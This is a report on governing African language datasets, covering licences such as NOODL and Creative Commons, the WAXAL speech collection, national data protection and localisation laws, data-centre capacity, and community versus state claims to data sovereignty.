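The terms for Common Voice are those that *Building low-resource African language corpora* reports for its voice data. A company will pay for DhoNam only if it contains something the other three lack, such as a dialect or a subject. The same researcher led AfriVoices-KE and DhoNam, so differing beliefs about openness do not fully explain the difference in terms. A community that wants to charge for its language data needs most of the people who record the language to agree, or at least to record something that nobody else has.

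DhoNam's makers distribute it through the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where providers share AI datasets but keep control and ownership of them. Tarkowski describes the platform's approach as deliberately adding friction. A developer who owes the providers a benefit has to find out who they are and what they want, while an ordinary open licence lets developers take the data without speaking to anyone.

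### WAXAL and what an owner still controls

African universities and companies collected the speech in Google's WAXAL collection between January 2021 and March 2024. The main partners were Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, with Media Trust and Loud and Clear recording studio voices. According to Google's *Introducing WAXAL*, the partners keep ownership of what they collected. The collection is openly licensed, and anyone can download it for free.

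Google has published several different sizes for WAXAL.

| Source | Languages | Transcribed speech | Studio recordings for speech synthesis | Stated licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset card, January 2026 | 27 | about 1,250 hours | over 180 hours | CC BY for Ghana's languages, CC BY-SA for the rest |
| Announcement, March 2026 | 27 | about 1,846 hours | over 565 hours | CC BY |
| Latest version of the paper | 27 | about 2,340 hours | about 247 hours | CC BY |

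The first row comes from *WaxalNLP*, the Hugging Face page where users download the data. The second comes from *WAXAL* by Siyavora and Diack (2026), and the third from the research paper, also called *WAXAL*, by Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026).

Of the 27 languages, 19 have everyday speech for training speech recognisers, and the other eight, including Dholuo, have only studio recordings. Two of those eight, Fante and Twi, are varieties of Akan, which is already among the 19, so counting them as Akan would give 25 languages.

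The transcribed hours probably grew because more of the existing recordings were transcribed, since collection ended in March 2024. Diack and colleagues count over 14,100 hours of everyday speech, about a sixth of it transcribed. The studio figures are harder to reconcile. They rise and then fall by more than half, perhaps because each version counted different files. Anyone who quotes a size for WAXAL should give the version.

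An owner who has released data under a Creative Commons licence cannot revoke the permission of people who follow its terms. Makerere University therefore cannot refuse a particular company, charge it, or require it to report what it built. The university can still sue someone who omits the credit or ignores the share-alike condition. It can also license the same recordings separately, for example to a company that would pay to avoid share-alike. It can set new terms for anything it has not yet released. However, WAXAL includes even the untranscribed audio, so little of this collection can be left to release.

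The partners had limited freedom to choose other terms because Google and the Gates Foundation paid for the collection under an agreement that the data would be openly accessible. Tarkowski reports Okorie's complaint that funders of African datasets often prescribe the licence, typically CC0. Okorie wants funders to let grantees choose.

Within those limits, four of the five partners in the January card chose to release their data under CC BY-SA, but Google's announcement and paper describe the whole collection as CC BY. A company that relied on the paper could publish an adapted version of the Dholuo recordings under closed terms and unknowingly breach the owner's licence.

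Openness has also brought results that a more restrictive licence might have delayed. Diack and colleagues tested speech recognisers from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 19 African languages, before and after training them on WAXAL. The average word error rate fell from 122% to 51% for OpenAI's Whisper, from 98% to 43% for Google's model and from 51% to 42% for Meta's. (The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add words that nobody spoke.) The models still get about half the words wrong, but speakers of languages such as Shona and Lingala will be the first to notice the improvement.

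The partners also gained, and have since published a 5,000-hour corpus of five Ghanaian languages and the first open dataset of speech from Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy. Funding, equipment and training helped them do this more than legal ownership did, because the licence would have let any other laboratory study the released recordings.

### Open licences that do not fit together

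The mislabelling of WAXAL is one of four kinds of failure that van Gassen (2026) found in *Open but Incompatible*, an audit of more than twenty families of African language corpora. The audit traces where each corpus came from, sorts licences into six tiers by what can be combined with what, and applies the result to the languages Kituba, Zarma and Moore.

JW300 is an example of outright prohibition. It was available on OPUS, a large public collection of translated texts, until a legal audit confirmed that it violated the terms of service of its source site. Tanzil, a collection of Quran translations, is labelled CC BY but also has a condition against derivatives that the label does not mention. The Congolese Radio Corpus is largely inaccessible for a reason unrelated to permission, because it consists of links to recordings and 402 of the 405 links are dead.

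Licence conditions can conflict when datasets are combined. Suppose a researcher wants to publish one Zarma dataset from two sources, one under CC BY-SA and the other under CC BY-NC. CC BY-SA requires the combined dataset to carry the same licence, which allows commercial use, but CC BY-NC forbids commercial use. No licence satisfies both conditions, so the researcher may publish the two sources separately but not combined. A "no derivatives" condition is more restrictive. Van Gassen explains in an abstract in *Proceedings of Resources for African Indigenous Languages (RAIL) 2026 @ LREC 2026* (2026) that it prohibits people from redistributing a version that they have annotated or split into words, which are the usual first steps in preparing text for a model.

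NOODL adds to the number of incompatible licences. Its share-alike clause requires adapted data to be released under NOODL or a similar licence, while CC BY-SA requires CC BY-SA, so nobody could publish DhoNam and WAXAL's Dholuo recordings as one dataset without separate permission from an owner. Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025), in *Mafoko*, faced this problem when they gathered 25,189 entries from South African term lists and released them under NOODL. They had to release a 100-entry robotics glossary separately under its original non-commercial share-alike licence.

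Once datasets with different licences have been combined and edited, it is often impossible to work out which terms apply to which sentences. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) holds 24,905 Yoruba sentences, of which about 11,000 came from two earlier datasets with non-commercial terms, according to its records. Editors had shortened and split the sentences and replaced names, and a search for the originals found 65 exact matches and 921 with substantial overlap. The makers therefore put the whole corpus under a non-commercial licence. Some of the sentences are also on Common Voice under CC0, which allows anyone to sell them.

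Van Gassen argues that following licences is an ethical minimum, because African language communities have few ways to seek redress when someone ignores their terms. However, in a language with little text, the portion whose licences allow training may be too small to train a model, and a large company with lawyers can take a legal risk that a graduate student cannot.

### Do conditions enclose the commons?

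Advocates of openness resisted NOODL when Okorie and Omino proposed it, because they saw it as restricting something that everyone could share. An American company that trains on DhoNam does not reduce the data available to the start-up in Nairobi. Charging the company might bring in some income, but it might also lead the company to leave out Dholuo, and Akinyi would then have one fewer service that works in her language. The JW300 case strengthens this objection, since African researchers lost a valuable resource when a rights holder refused to let them use it.

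Okorie and Omino reply that equal terms produce unequal results when users have very different resources. They borrow the argument from *Blind SA*, a 2022 judgment of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not require blind readers to get the same permissions as everyone else, because this kept them from books that others could simply read. By the same reasoning, a licence that gives a multinational and a small African laboratory identical rights favours the one that already has the processors. Okorie and Omino also point out that NOODL excludes nobody, keeps the attribution and share-alike terms of open licences, and gives developers in most of the world the data for free.

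The dispute depends mostly on whether a foreign company's use of the data makes local developers worse off. It might, because the market for a Dholuo recogniser is small and the first good product may take most of it. Okorie and Omino tell a story in which researchers in five countries release data for 20 African languages under CC0. A technology giant turns the data into a translation tool that the schools and start-ups that contributed cannot afford. Okorie and Omino invented the characters but based them on years of conversations with African developers. The story shows how the harm could happen, but not how often it does. WAXAL's measured improvements are stronger evidence that openness makes models better, but they don't show who will earn money from those models or what Akinyi will pay.

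Benefit-sharing could address both concerns if providers kept their demands modest. A company that gives the university processor time can still launch its product, and the university is more likely to be able to launch its own.

These conditions are harder to defend for test data. NOODL's duty to provide a benefit covers any use, so an American team checking a model's safety in Dholuo would owe one just as a team building a product would. A provider could ask testers only for a copy of the results, which would be sensible because there is already little outside testing in such languages. Mafoko shows why this testing matters. It proposes its term lists as a benchmark for machine translation, and notes that Tshivenda has one word for a register in mathematics and another for an electoral register. A model that confuses the two could mislead a voter.

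Testers often cannot get the data. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) surveyed the Hausa datasets that developers could use to make models safer. The makers of one promising dataset announced its release but never published it. Another is available only on request, with no stated licence or size. The paper for a third describes 986 Hausa items, but only 300 are online. Licence conditions did not cause these gaps, so a more open licence would not fill them.

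### Who would enforce the terms

Few people have yet used NOODL, so nobody has much experience of enforcing it. In April 2026 Tarkowski counted only one dataset under the licence, DhoNam, but missed Mafoko, which had adopted it in 2025. The Setswana data followed in May 2026. These three datasets are small beside the thousands of hours available under Creative Commons terms. Marivate and colleagues expect institutions that are used to those terms to hesitate over a new licence. Tarkowski, writing for the Mozilla Foundation, whose data projects supported NOODL's development, is broadly sympathetic to the licence but calls it an experiment.

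An ordinary open licence needs little attention after release. Under NOODL, somebody has to negotiate benefits, check where users are, track what they do and pursue those who break the terms. A university department could do this for five users but not for five hundred, and the work could cost more than the benefits bring in. Tarkowski thinks the licence needs a trusted institution to manage access for the community. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone act against them.

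Even if a community discovers that a company has used its recordings, the company may not have needed a licence. EU copyright law lets anyone with lawful access copy material for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has opted out. Research organisations may do so for scientific research even after an opt-out. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that also cover commercial developers. American companies rely on fair use, a flexible defence that courts apply case by case. Where an exception covers training, a company does not infringe copyright by ignoring NOODL, and the licence's duty to share benefits can be enforced only through a contract. If the company accepted terms in order to download the data, the provider may still be able to sue for breach, but a company that got the files from somebody else has not agreed to those terms.

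It is also doubtful that share-alike applies to a trained model. NOODL's clause covers "adapted material", meaning material derived from the data through changes that require the provider's permission. A corrected transcript clearly qualifies, but a trained model may contain nothing that a court would recognise as a copy of Akinyi's clip. The copyright scholars Kacper Szkalej and Martin Senftleben, who examined the same question for Creative Commons licences in 2024, concluded that share-alike loses most of its effect where the law exempts training. To extend it to models, licensors would have to reserve their rights against data mining, then permit training on condition that developers pass on the share-alike terms. Those terms would have to bind everyone who receives the model or uses its output, through a chain of contracts. A small university would have to monitor every party in that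 chain.

Te Hiku shares recordings only with developers who sign a licence. It therefore has a stronger claim against a few known parties instead of a weak claim against everyone, but fewer people can use the recordings. Licensing also cannot control recordings that have already been released. For those, Okorie and Omino propose that public bodies set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's datasets.

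## African laws on where data is stored and when it may leave

A statute can bind a developer who has never accepted a licence. By early 2026 more than 40 African countries had data protection laws and 38 had a working regulator, according to *The Legislative Surge and Its Limits* (2026), an article by Forus, an international network of civil society groups. These laws protect personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. They put duties on the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

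These laws give rights to individuals. Akinyi has rights over a recording of her voice, but Luo speakers as a people have none over Dholuo. Keeping citizens' data within a country's borders is therefore quite different from following the CARE principles, although people call both "data sovereignty".

### Four kinds of rule

Rwanda and Zambia require personal data to be stored in the country by default. Article 50 of Rwanda's 2021 law, which Arxia reproduces in *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy (DPP Law)*, requires controllers to store personal data in Rwanda unless they hold a certificate from the regulator that authorises storage abroad. Article 48 separately allows them to transfer data abroad if they have the regulator's authorisation or the person's consent, or if the transfer is necessary for one of several purposes. A clinic could send a patient's scan to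 a specialist in India with the patient's consent, but it would need a certificate to keep its records on an Indian server. allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* tells companies to get authorisation for transfers as well, which is the cautious reading of the law.

Supporters of Rwanda's data protection law expected it to let data leave the country. *Rwanda passes new law protecting personal data*, an announcement from the technology ministry (MINICT), quoted the head of a policy centre in Kigali, who linked the law to cross-border data flows and AI. Their expectation makes sense if the regulator grants certificates freely.

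Section 70 of Zambia's *Data Protection Act, 2021* (ZambiaLII, 2021) requires controllers to store and process personal data in Zambia. The minister can list categories that may go abroad, but sensitive data must stay. *Examining Sensitive Personal Data Protection and Data Sovereignty in Zambia* gives health records, biometrics, religious beliefs and political opinions as examples. Yet section 71 permits a transfer of sensitive data if the person explicitly consents. A hospital could perhaps send a copy abroad if it keeps and processes the original in Zambia, but section 70 does not mention copies, so a careful lawyer would ask the commissioner first.

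Kenya requires only a local copy of some kinds of data. Regulation 26 in Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* lets organisations either process the data in Kenya or keep one "serving copy" there. It applies to data on civil registration, elections, public finances, protected computer systems, basic education, and primary or secondary health care. For example, under the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026), a hospital that runs its patient records on servers abroad complies by keeping an accurate, up-to-date copy in Kenya.

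Conditional transfer lets data leave a country only if the sender meets set conditions. Kenya uses it for personal data generally and accepts any of four grounds: safeguards that bind the recipient, a decision by the data commissioner that the destination protects data adequately, necessity, or consent. The safeguards must be "essentially equivalent" to Kenyan law, but a company can instead rely on necessity, which includes its legitimate interests. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner says that these may include running more efficiently on a foreign cloud. Sensitive data, by contrast, can leave only with both consent and confirmed safeguards.

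Nigeria and South Africa also allow data transfers abroad only under certain conditions. Algeria's 2018 law also requires controllers to ask the national authority before sending personal data abroad. A July 2025 amendment introduced data classification and a "dual-regime" framework for transfers, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor to regulate AI*.

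A government can also write rules for one sector or for its own records, and Nigeria has several. Such rules need not concern personal data.

| Country | Provision | Data covered | Main exceptions or grounds for transfer | Regulator | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | Storage at home: Law 058/2021, arts 48–50 | All personal data | Certificate for storage abroad; consent or necessity for transfers | National Cyber Security Authority | Rwf5 million or 1% of global turnover |
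| Zambia | Storage at home: Data Protection Act 2021, ss. 70–71 | All personal data, with a stricter rule for sensitive data | Categories the minister lists; consent plus an approved contract; emergencies | Data Protection Commissioner | 300,000 penalty units and three years in prison, but ss. 70–71 name no offence |
| Kenya | Local copy and conditional transfer: Data Protection Act 2019, ss. 48–50; regulations 26 and 40–48 | Copy rule: six public purposes. Transfer rule: all personal data | Safeguards, adequacy, necessity or consent | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | KSh5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower |
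| Nigeria | Conditional transfer: Data Protection Act 2023, ss. 41–43 | All personal data | Adequate protection abroad, consent or another listed ground | Nigeria Data Protection Commission | ₦10 million or 2% of gross revenue, whichever is greater |
| South Africa | Conditional transfer: Protection of Personal Information Act 2013 (POPIA), s. 72 | All personal information | Adequate law or contract abroad, consent, or necessity for a contract | Information Regulator | Fine of R10 million; ten years in prison for the gravest offences |
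| Algeria | Conditional transfer with authorisation: Law 18-07 of 2018, art. 44, amended by Law 25-11 of 2025 | All personal data | Consent, necessity or a treaty | National data protection authority | Five years in prison and a fine of 1 million dinars (2018 text) |

### Why lawyers say Nigeria has no general localisation law

An analysis from the legal publisher Chambers reads Nigeria's Act as allowing controllers to store data abroad if it will be well protected there. On that reading, Nigeria has no law that requires everybody to keep data in the country. Some accounts make the same rule sound like a ban. KPMG's earlier *President signs the Nigerian Data Protection Bill 2023 into law* (2023) said that organisations could "no longer transfer data outside Nigeria" unless something in the receiving country, such as a law or binding corporate rules, gave the data adequate protection.

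Other Nigerian rules do require particular data to be stored in the country. In June 2026 the central bank told financial institutions and payment companies to store and manage records of payments made in Nigeria inside the country by 1 January 2027. The government's technology agency has proposed technical standards under which public bodies would host their more sensitive data in Nigeria, and has issued a framework for classifying data by sensitivity. Chambers expects future rules to follow these classifications instead of treating all data alike.

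A university in Kano can store Hausa speech on a server in Ireland if it meets Nigeria's conditions for transferring data abroad. A Lagos bank that wants to train a fraud detector on its payment records would need to know whether it may train on a copy abroad while the original stays in Nigeria. Customers' consent does not settle this, because the central bank's aim is to supervise the payment system.

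### Health records, voices, text and test questions

The four kinds of rule have very different effects on the data that AI developers want.

| | Storage at home (Rwanda, Zambia) | Local copy (Kenya) | Conditional transfer (Nigeria, South Africa, Algeria) | Sector or government rule (Nigeria) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable health records | Stay unless an exception applies | A copy stays | May leave on conditions | May have to stay if a public body holds them |
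| Voice recordings | Stay if someone could identify the speaker | No copy needed, unless a clinic, school or other listed service made them | May leave on conditions if someone could identify the speaker | Usually outside the rule |
| Anonymised text corpus | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Inside if it comes from payment records or sensitive government files |
| Test questions | Outside, unless they describe real people | Outside, unless they describe real people | Outside, unless they describe real people | Inside if a public body classes them as sensitive |

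If an American company wants a Kenyan hospital's records to train a model that decides which patients to see first, the hospital must keep a copy in Kenya, get each patient's consent and confirm the company's safeguards. It must also assess the risks beforehand and record when the data left, who received it and why. The company may not pass the records on for purposes of its own, such as improving its products, and must delete or return them when the contract ends.

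A software company would struggle to get round this by using regulation 57, which exempts certain "permitted health situations", including health research, from the Act. The regulation sets conditions that fit a patient's relatives and carers. For example, the recipient has to be a person responsible for the patient.

In Rwanda the company would need a certificate from the regulator to keep the records in America. In Zambia it might have to train the model on a Zambian server.

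Voice recordings are harder to classify. The university has Akinyi's ID and phone number, so it, at least, could link her to her clip. Removing her name does not make the clip anonymous, since people who know her would recognise her voice. Kenya's Act also lists voice recognition among its biometric techniques and classifies information that reveals someone's ethnic origin as sensitive. A recording of an identifiable person speaking fluent Dholuo arguably reveals that person's ethnic origin.

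If the clip is personal data, Kenya's transfer rules are hard to reconcile with open licences. Regulation 47 requires the sender to forbid the recipient from sending the data on to another country without authorisation. The April 2026 guidance calls for written authorisation that names the third party, place and purpose, whereas CC BY authorises everyone in advance. A university that follows the guidance could share recordings with developers who sign a contract, as Te Hiku does, but could hardly put them on Hugging Face for anyone to copy.

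None of the laws on personal data apply to an anonymised text corpus. Whoever compiles it has to do more than delete the names, because under the Kenyan guidance organisations should consider the risk that a reader could still identify someone. Rwanda's law makes unlawful re-identification an offence, according to the contents list of *Official Gazette n° Special of 15/10/2021* (2021). Once the text is properly anonymised, though, a company can take it anywhere. Zambia requires private researchers to anonymise any personal data they use for science, which adds to the data that can leave freely. The laws also don't cover a book of Luo folk tales, even if Luo elders feel strongly about its use.

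Most test questions, such as "How many millilitres of pesticide go into a 20-litre tank?", also fall outside data protection laws because they contain no personal data. The names of the people who graded the answers are personal data, but the test set's owner can remove them. Kenya therefore cannot use its data protection law to keep a held-out test set away from developers, and the owner has to rely on secrecy and contracts.

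A developer that trains a model on a leaked set of invented questions breaks no data protection rule, but the law does apply to a test that uses real patients' notes. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner treats processing on a foreign cloud as a transfer, so a hospital that enters those notes into a model on an American server is exporting sensitive data and needs the patients' consent.

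### A model trained on lawfully exported data

If the American company has its consents and safeguards, it can train its model in Virginia, delete the hospital's records at the end of the contract and still keep the model, because the Kenyan guidance does not mention models built from the records.

Rwanda's law did cover the training, because it defines processing to include any use of personal data and applies to foreign organisations that process data about people in Rwanda. Kenyan rules also required the company to use data only for purposes compatible with the original one, so it could not have used records that patients shared for triage to train a model for pricing insurance.

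Whether the law still covers a finished model depends on whether the model's parameters are personal data. The Rwandan, Kenyan and Zambian provisions on storage and transfer do not mention models. Under the ordinary definition of personal data, a model would count only if someone could use it to learn about an identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board interpreted the EU's similar law in much the same way in December 2024, saying that developers cannot assume a trained model is anonymous and that regulators should look at how easily someone could extract the training data. African regulators do not have to follow the Board. Under this approach, the law still covers a model that can reproduce an unusual patient's notes, but not one that has only learned which symptoms occur together. It would almost never cover a Dholuo speech recogniser.

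Even when a model is covered, the country of origin has few ways to act. Kenya's commissioner can prohibit or suspend transfers to protect people's rights, under a section reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Data Protection* (2019). This threat is serious for a company that receives patient records every day, but less so for a developer that needs to export a training set only once. After a conviction, a Zambian court can order the forfeiture or deletion of the medium that contains the data, but this will not achieve much if the medium is in another country.

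The hospital has more bargaining power before it sends the records. It can include the model in the contract and require the company to provide a free copy, to let the hospital test each new version, or to delete the model if the company breaks the terms.

### Data protection law as a substitute for AI law

African governments are also using these laws to regulate AI. TechCabal reports that analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum, a global privacy organisation, call this a "backdoor". The approach is practical because the regulator already exists and many AI systems run on personal data. Kenya's 2021 regulations, for example, require an organisation that lets software make decisions about people to tell them so, explain the logic, work to prevent errors and discriminatory effects, and let them ask for a human to intervene. But the regulations define an automated decision as one made "without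 any human involvement", so a clinic could avoid these requirements by having a nurse approve whatever the model suggests.

Much of the motive for these laws has come from lending. According to TechCabal, a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa found that a large Nigerian lender's system approved women's loans at a 23% lower rate than men's, although women had better repayment records.

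Angola's proposal is the most detailed of those described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. In March 2025 its regulator opened a consultation on a draft that would:

- make lenders explain the algorithm and criteria behind a credit decision
- let people challenge an AI system's decision and demand that a human take part
- ban AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities or profile them in discriminatory ways
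- make it a crime to scrape or copy personal data without consent or legal authority, whatever the purpose

The scraping clause matters most for training data. It would apply even to a developer who collects Angolans' social media posts without asking an Angolan institution for anything, but it would not protect text that contains no personal data.

Unusually, Ghana's Data Protection Bill of 2025 would make personal data the property of the person it describes. Organisations that hold the data would be custodians with a duty of care, and would not gain ownership by processing it. That might help someone in Akinyi's position object to a new use of her voice. It could also make collective control harder, since each speaker would own a separate piece of the dataset.

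Two bills in Nigeria's parliament would amend the country's data protection law. A Senate bill would require social media companies to open offices in Nigeria, which some civil society groups object falls outside the purpose of a data protection law. A 2025 House bill would require app developers to register with the regulator, keep records of their data processing and assess its risks every year. The Future of Privacy Forum found little news of progress on either bill.

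Separate AI laws are also under way. Senator Karen Nyamu introduced an Artificial Intelligence Bill in Kenya's Senate on 19 February 2026.

South Africa's communications department gazetted a draft AI policy on 10 April 2026, but the government withdrew it the same month, after journalists noticed that some of its academic citations did not exist. Officials had used a language model to help write the draft, as Moloto (2026) recounts in *The illusion of African AI sovereignty*. The policy would not have been binding law, and the country still depends mainly on POPIA. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Shirley Genga, points out that POPIA can govern how companies collect and use identifiable data but does not cover the whole life of an AI system.

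This limit applies to data protection law everywhere. If a phone service mishears Akinyi and tells her to use ten times too much pesticide, it may still have handled her personal data properly. A regulator who wanted to make the company test the service on spoken Dholuo quantities would need a different law.

### Enforcement against foreign companies

Regulators have started to issue fines and orders. In July 2025 Nigeria's commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766 million (about $500,000) for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing, which affected even non-subscribers. Kenya's commissioner fined Roma School 4.55 million shillings (about $35,000) in September 2023 for publishing pictures of children without their parents' consent.

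Uganda's data regulator ordered Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp to register and follow the country's data transfer rules, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda data regulator orders Meta WhatsApp LLC to comply*. The companies had argued in effect that they were outside the regulator's authority because they had no office or registered company in Uganda. The regulator ruled that handling the data of people in Uganda was enough to bring them under its authority.

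Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, scanned people's irises in Kenya. A parliamentary inquiry in 2023 led to proposals to require foreign companies to prove they have registered locally before they handle Kenyans' data, and to disclose how they use and store it. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

None of these cases was about training a model on exported data, although Worldcoin and MultiChoice come close. They show that regulators will act against large companies, but the penalties may not worry an AI developer. Kenya's maximum fine is the lower of 5 million shillings and 1% of turnover, so for Microsoft or Google it is under $40,000. Roma School was fined about nine tenths of the maximum. Rwanda's fine of 1% of global turnover would be a much bigger threat if a court in the company's home country would help collect it.

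Regulators are also short of staff. Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Future of Privacy Forum's work in Africa, told TechCabal that the institutional maturity of most regulators is "still quite young". In Kenya, a company that plans something risky, such as processing biometric data on a large scale, must first assess the effects. If it submits the assessment and hears nothing for sixty days, the assessment counts as approved under the regulations, even if the regulator has been too busy to read it.

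The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner warns that cooperation between national regulators is often slow, which matters most when the data is already abroad.

### Data centres, power and foreign clouds

A local storage rule can work only if the country has somewhere to store the data. In mid-2025 Africa had about 223 of the world's more than 11,800 data centres, spread across 38 countries, and under 1% of global capacity. South Africa had the most, with 61. Forus reports that most African countries depend entirely on hosting abroad.

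Nigeria had about 17 working data centres in early 2026, none above 20 megawatts. Kasi Cloud was due to open the first phase of a new Lagos site that April, with 5.5 megawatts. A campus for training or running the largest AI models usually needs 50 to 100 megawatts or more. Kasi Cloud plans to reach 100, but Nigeria's grid cannot reliably supply that much, so a site of that size would probably have to generate most of its own power. JURIST cites a UN estimate that cooling uses up to 25.5 million litres of water a year per megawatt.

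These limits matter less for low-resource languages than the comparison with the biggest AI companies suggests. A dense rack of AI processors draws 50 to 150 kilowatts, so 5.5 megawatts could power about 37 to 110 racks, before accounting for cooling. A Dholuo speech recogniser needs far less, and Muchai and colleagues' tests needed only one processor. Nigeria could store every speech dataset mentioned so far and test models on them, but could not train a rival to the leading chatbots.

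Ownership is a bigger difficulty, because foreign vendors supply 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services, according to figures that Moloto reports. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* names Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Huawei as the main ones. Microsoft serves customers across southern Africa from its data centres in South Africa. These are closer to a Zambian hospital than data centres in Virginia, but both count as foreign under section 70.

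At a ministers' conference in Morocco in April 2026, the head of Africa Data Centres called for ten times the continent's current capacity. allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026) reports that participants also discussed "data embassies", shared sites where a country could store data outside its borders and keep sovereignty over it. A small country could use one to avoid paying for its own data centre. Zambia's minister could list categories of ordinary data that may be stored in one, but the Act would need amending before sensitive data could go there.

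### The case for storing data at home

The best argument for localisation is that it makes the law easier to enforce against foreign companies. Uganda can order Meta to comply, but if Meta refuses, the regulator has no server to inspect and perhaps no local assets to seize. A server in Kampala would give it something to inspect and seize. Kenya's regulations use local storage as an enforcement tool. If a company abroad suffers a breach or violates the Act, does nothing about it and then obstructs the investigation, the minister can order it to process the data in Kenya or keep a copy there. This seems a sensible use of localisation, because the burden falls on companies that have given the state a reason to distrust them.

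The security argument for keeping data in the country is weaker, because encryption already deals with most of the risk that data will be intercepted on its way abroad. A single local data centre with an unreliable power supply may also be more likely to lose the data than a large cloud company that keeps copies in several places.

Localisation can also attract investment, since banks that must store their payment records in Nigeria will have to rent data-centre space there. Some of that rent will go abroad, because the American company Equinix is among the companies that have expanded in Nigeria. Huawei also sells data centres to African governments with the promise of sovereignty.

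African Business therefore argues that storing data locally on foreign-run systems changes little, because data becomes valuable through the systems that process it, and whoever runs those systems keeps most of the control and income. An American provider is also still subject to American courts. Replacing the foreign owner only partly helps. In October 2025 the South African company Altron announced the country's first "AI factory", a computing centre for building and running AI, but it uses chips and software from the American company NVIDIA.

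Broad localisation would also disadvantage the languages it is supposed to help. Dholuo is spoken in both Kenya and Tanzania, and a developer who had to keep each country's recordings on a separate server would find it harder to train one model on both. African Business accepts local storage for government, security, health and electoral data, but is wary of extending it much further. King'Ori similarly wants governments to identify which kinds of data should stay in the country for legal reasons.

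A Kenyan hospital that keeps its own up-to-date copy of its health records will still have its patients' histories if its overseas cloud provider raises its prices or cuts off the service. The hospital can also use that copy to test a new model without sending data abroad, provided that it has a processor to run the model on and the developer is willing to hand the model over.

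## When a government and a community both claim the data

Defenders of national storage laws often argue, much as Indigenous peoples do, that outsiders have taken valuable data for too long and that the people it came from should decide what happens to it. The two claims can support each other against a foreign company, but they conflict when the government and the community want different things. For example, if Kenya's health ministry wanted to give an American partner recordings from clinics in Homa Bay and Luo elders wanted to withhold them, both could say they were defending data sovereignty.

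Yew and colleagues sort claims to sovereignty into four kinds, and they put data storage rules and the First Nations' claim against Canada's federal government in different groups. Storage rules express a state's control over what crosses its borders, an idea which the paper traces in internet policy to a 2010 Chinese government white paper. The First Nations' claim is about who has authority inside the country. A government can therefore fully enforce a data localisation law and still give a people no say in how its ministries use the data.

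### CARE in a government's hands

A government could adopt a good deal of CARE, though each principle also contains something that only a community can supply.

| Principle | What a government can do | What needs a community body | How a storage law can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | Bargain for money, software or training | Decide whether the benefit is worth having, and check that it arrives | It may put off a developer who would have served the language |
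| Authority to control | Recognise the community's right in law | Give or refuse consent | It may stop the community from keeping its archive where it chooses |
| Responsibility | Pay for equipment and training | Judge whether the people using the data have treated it with respect | It may force a small archive to pay for hosting it cannot afford |
| Ethics | Punish misuse through regulators and courts | Say what would shame or endanger the group | It keeps the data within reach of the state, which may be the danger |

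Authority to control is the principle a government cannot adopt alone. A ministry can recognise a people's right to refuse the use of their data, but if it also decides whether to refuse, it is exercising that right in their place.

Storage laws can harm communities that span borders. The San, the historically hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa, live in several countries, with a small number in Zambia. If San groups wanted a single archive in South Africa for recordings of their languages, Zambia's storage rule would apply to any recording of an identifiable Zambian speaker. The archive would normally need an exception controlled by a minister or the data protection commissioner. But a local copy helps a community if the only other copy is in a European archive that does not answer the community's letters.

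### Who counts as Indigenous in Africa

CARE gives authority to Indigenous peoples, but several African governments have disputed that the term distinguishes some Africans from others. They usually argue that all Africans are Indigenous because the colonisers came from Europe, and that special rights for some groups would set citizens against each other. African states delayed the UN Declaration in 2006 partly on these grounds, and Kenya and Nigeria abstained when the General Assembly adopted it a year later. If everyone is Indigenous, CARE applies to the whole nation, and the government can present itself as the rightful holder of the data.

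In 2003 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty, considered whether a group identifies itself as Indigenous, has a special attachment to its land, and suffers marginalisation because its way of life differs from the dominant one. It gave little weight to who arrived first. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights recognised the Ogiek, a hunter-gatherer people whom Kenya had evicted from parts of the Mau Forest, as an Indigenous population. Kenya had denied that they were a distinct group.

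The Luo would probably not qualify under the Commission's approach, since about five million of them live in Kenya and Luo politicians have held some of the country's highest offices. Yet speech models still perform poorly in their language, Dholuo. Hausa speakers number in the tens of millions and have considerable political influence in Nigeria, but there is little safety data in Hausa. A language can be short of data without its speakers being marginalised at home. Speakers of such languages have a weaker case than the Ogiek for a veto against the state, but much the same case for a say over what foreign companies do.

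The Masakhane African Languages Hub avoids the definition by claiming "linguistic sovereignty" for African languages generally. Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty* describes this as local ownership and control, consent in a language participants understand, use only for the purposes they agreed to, and a say in what happens to the results. The Hub wants linguists, technologists, sociologists and civil society to make decisions together. That might produce good decisions, but it is closer to an expert panel that speakers could not vote out than to a people governing itself.

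### The American health agreements

The most closely watched recent dispute over national control arose from an aid programme, not an AI company. The United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025 and released the America First Global Health Strategy that September. According to KFF's *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), the strategy replaces earlier arrangements with five-year plans that Washington agrees separately with each country receiving its health aid. Think Global Health counted 36 signatories worldwide by 19 November 2026. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, count 22 in Africa within about three months.

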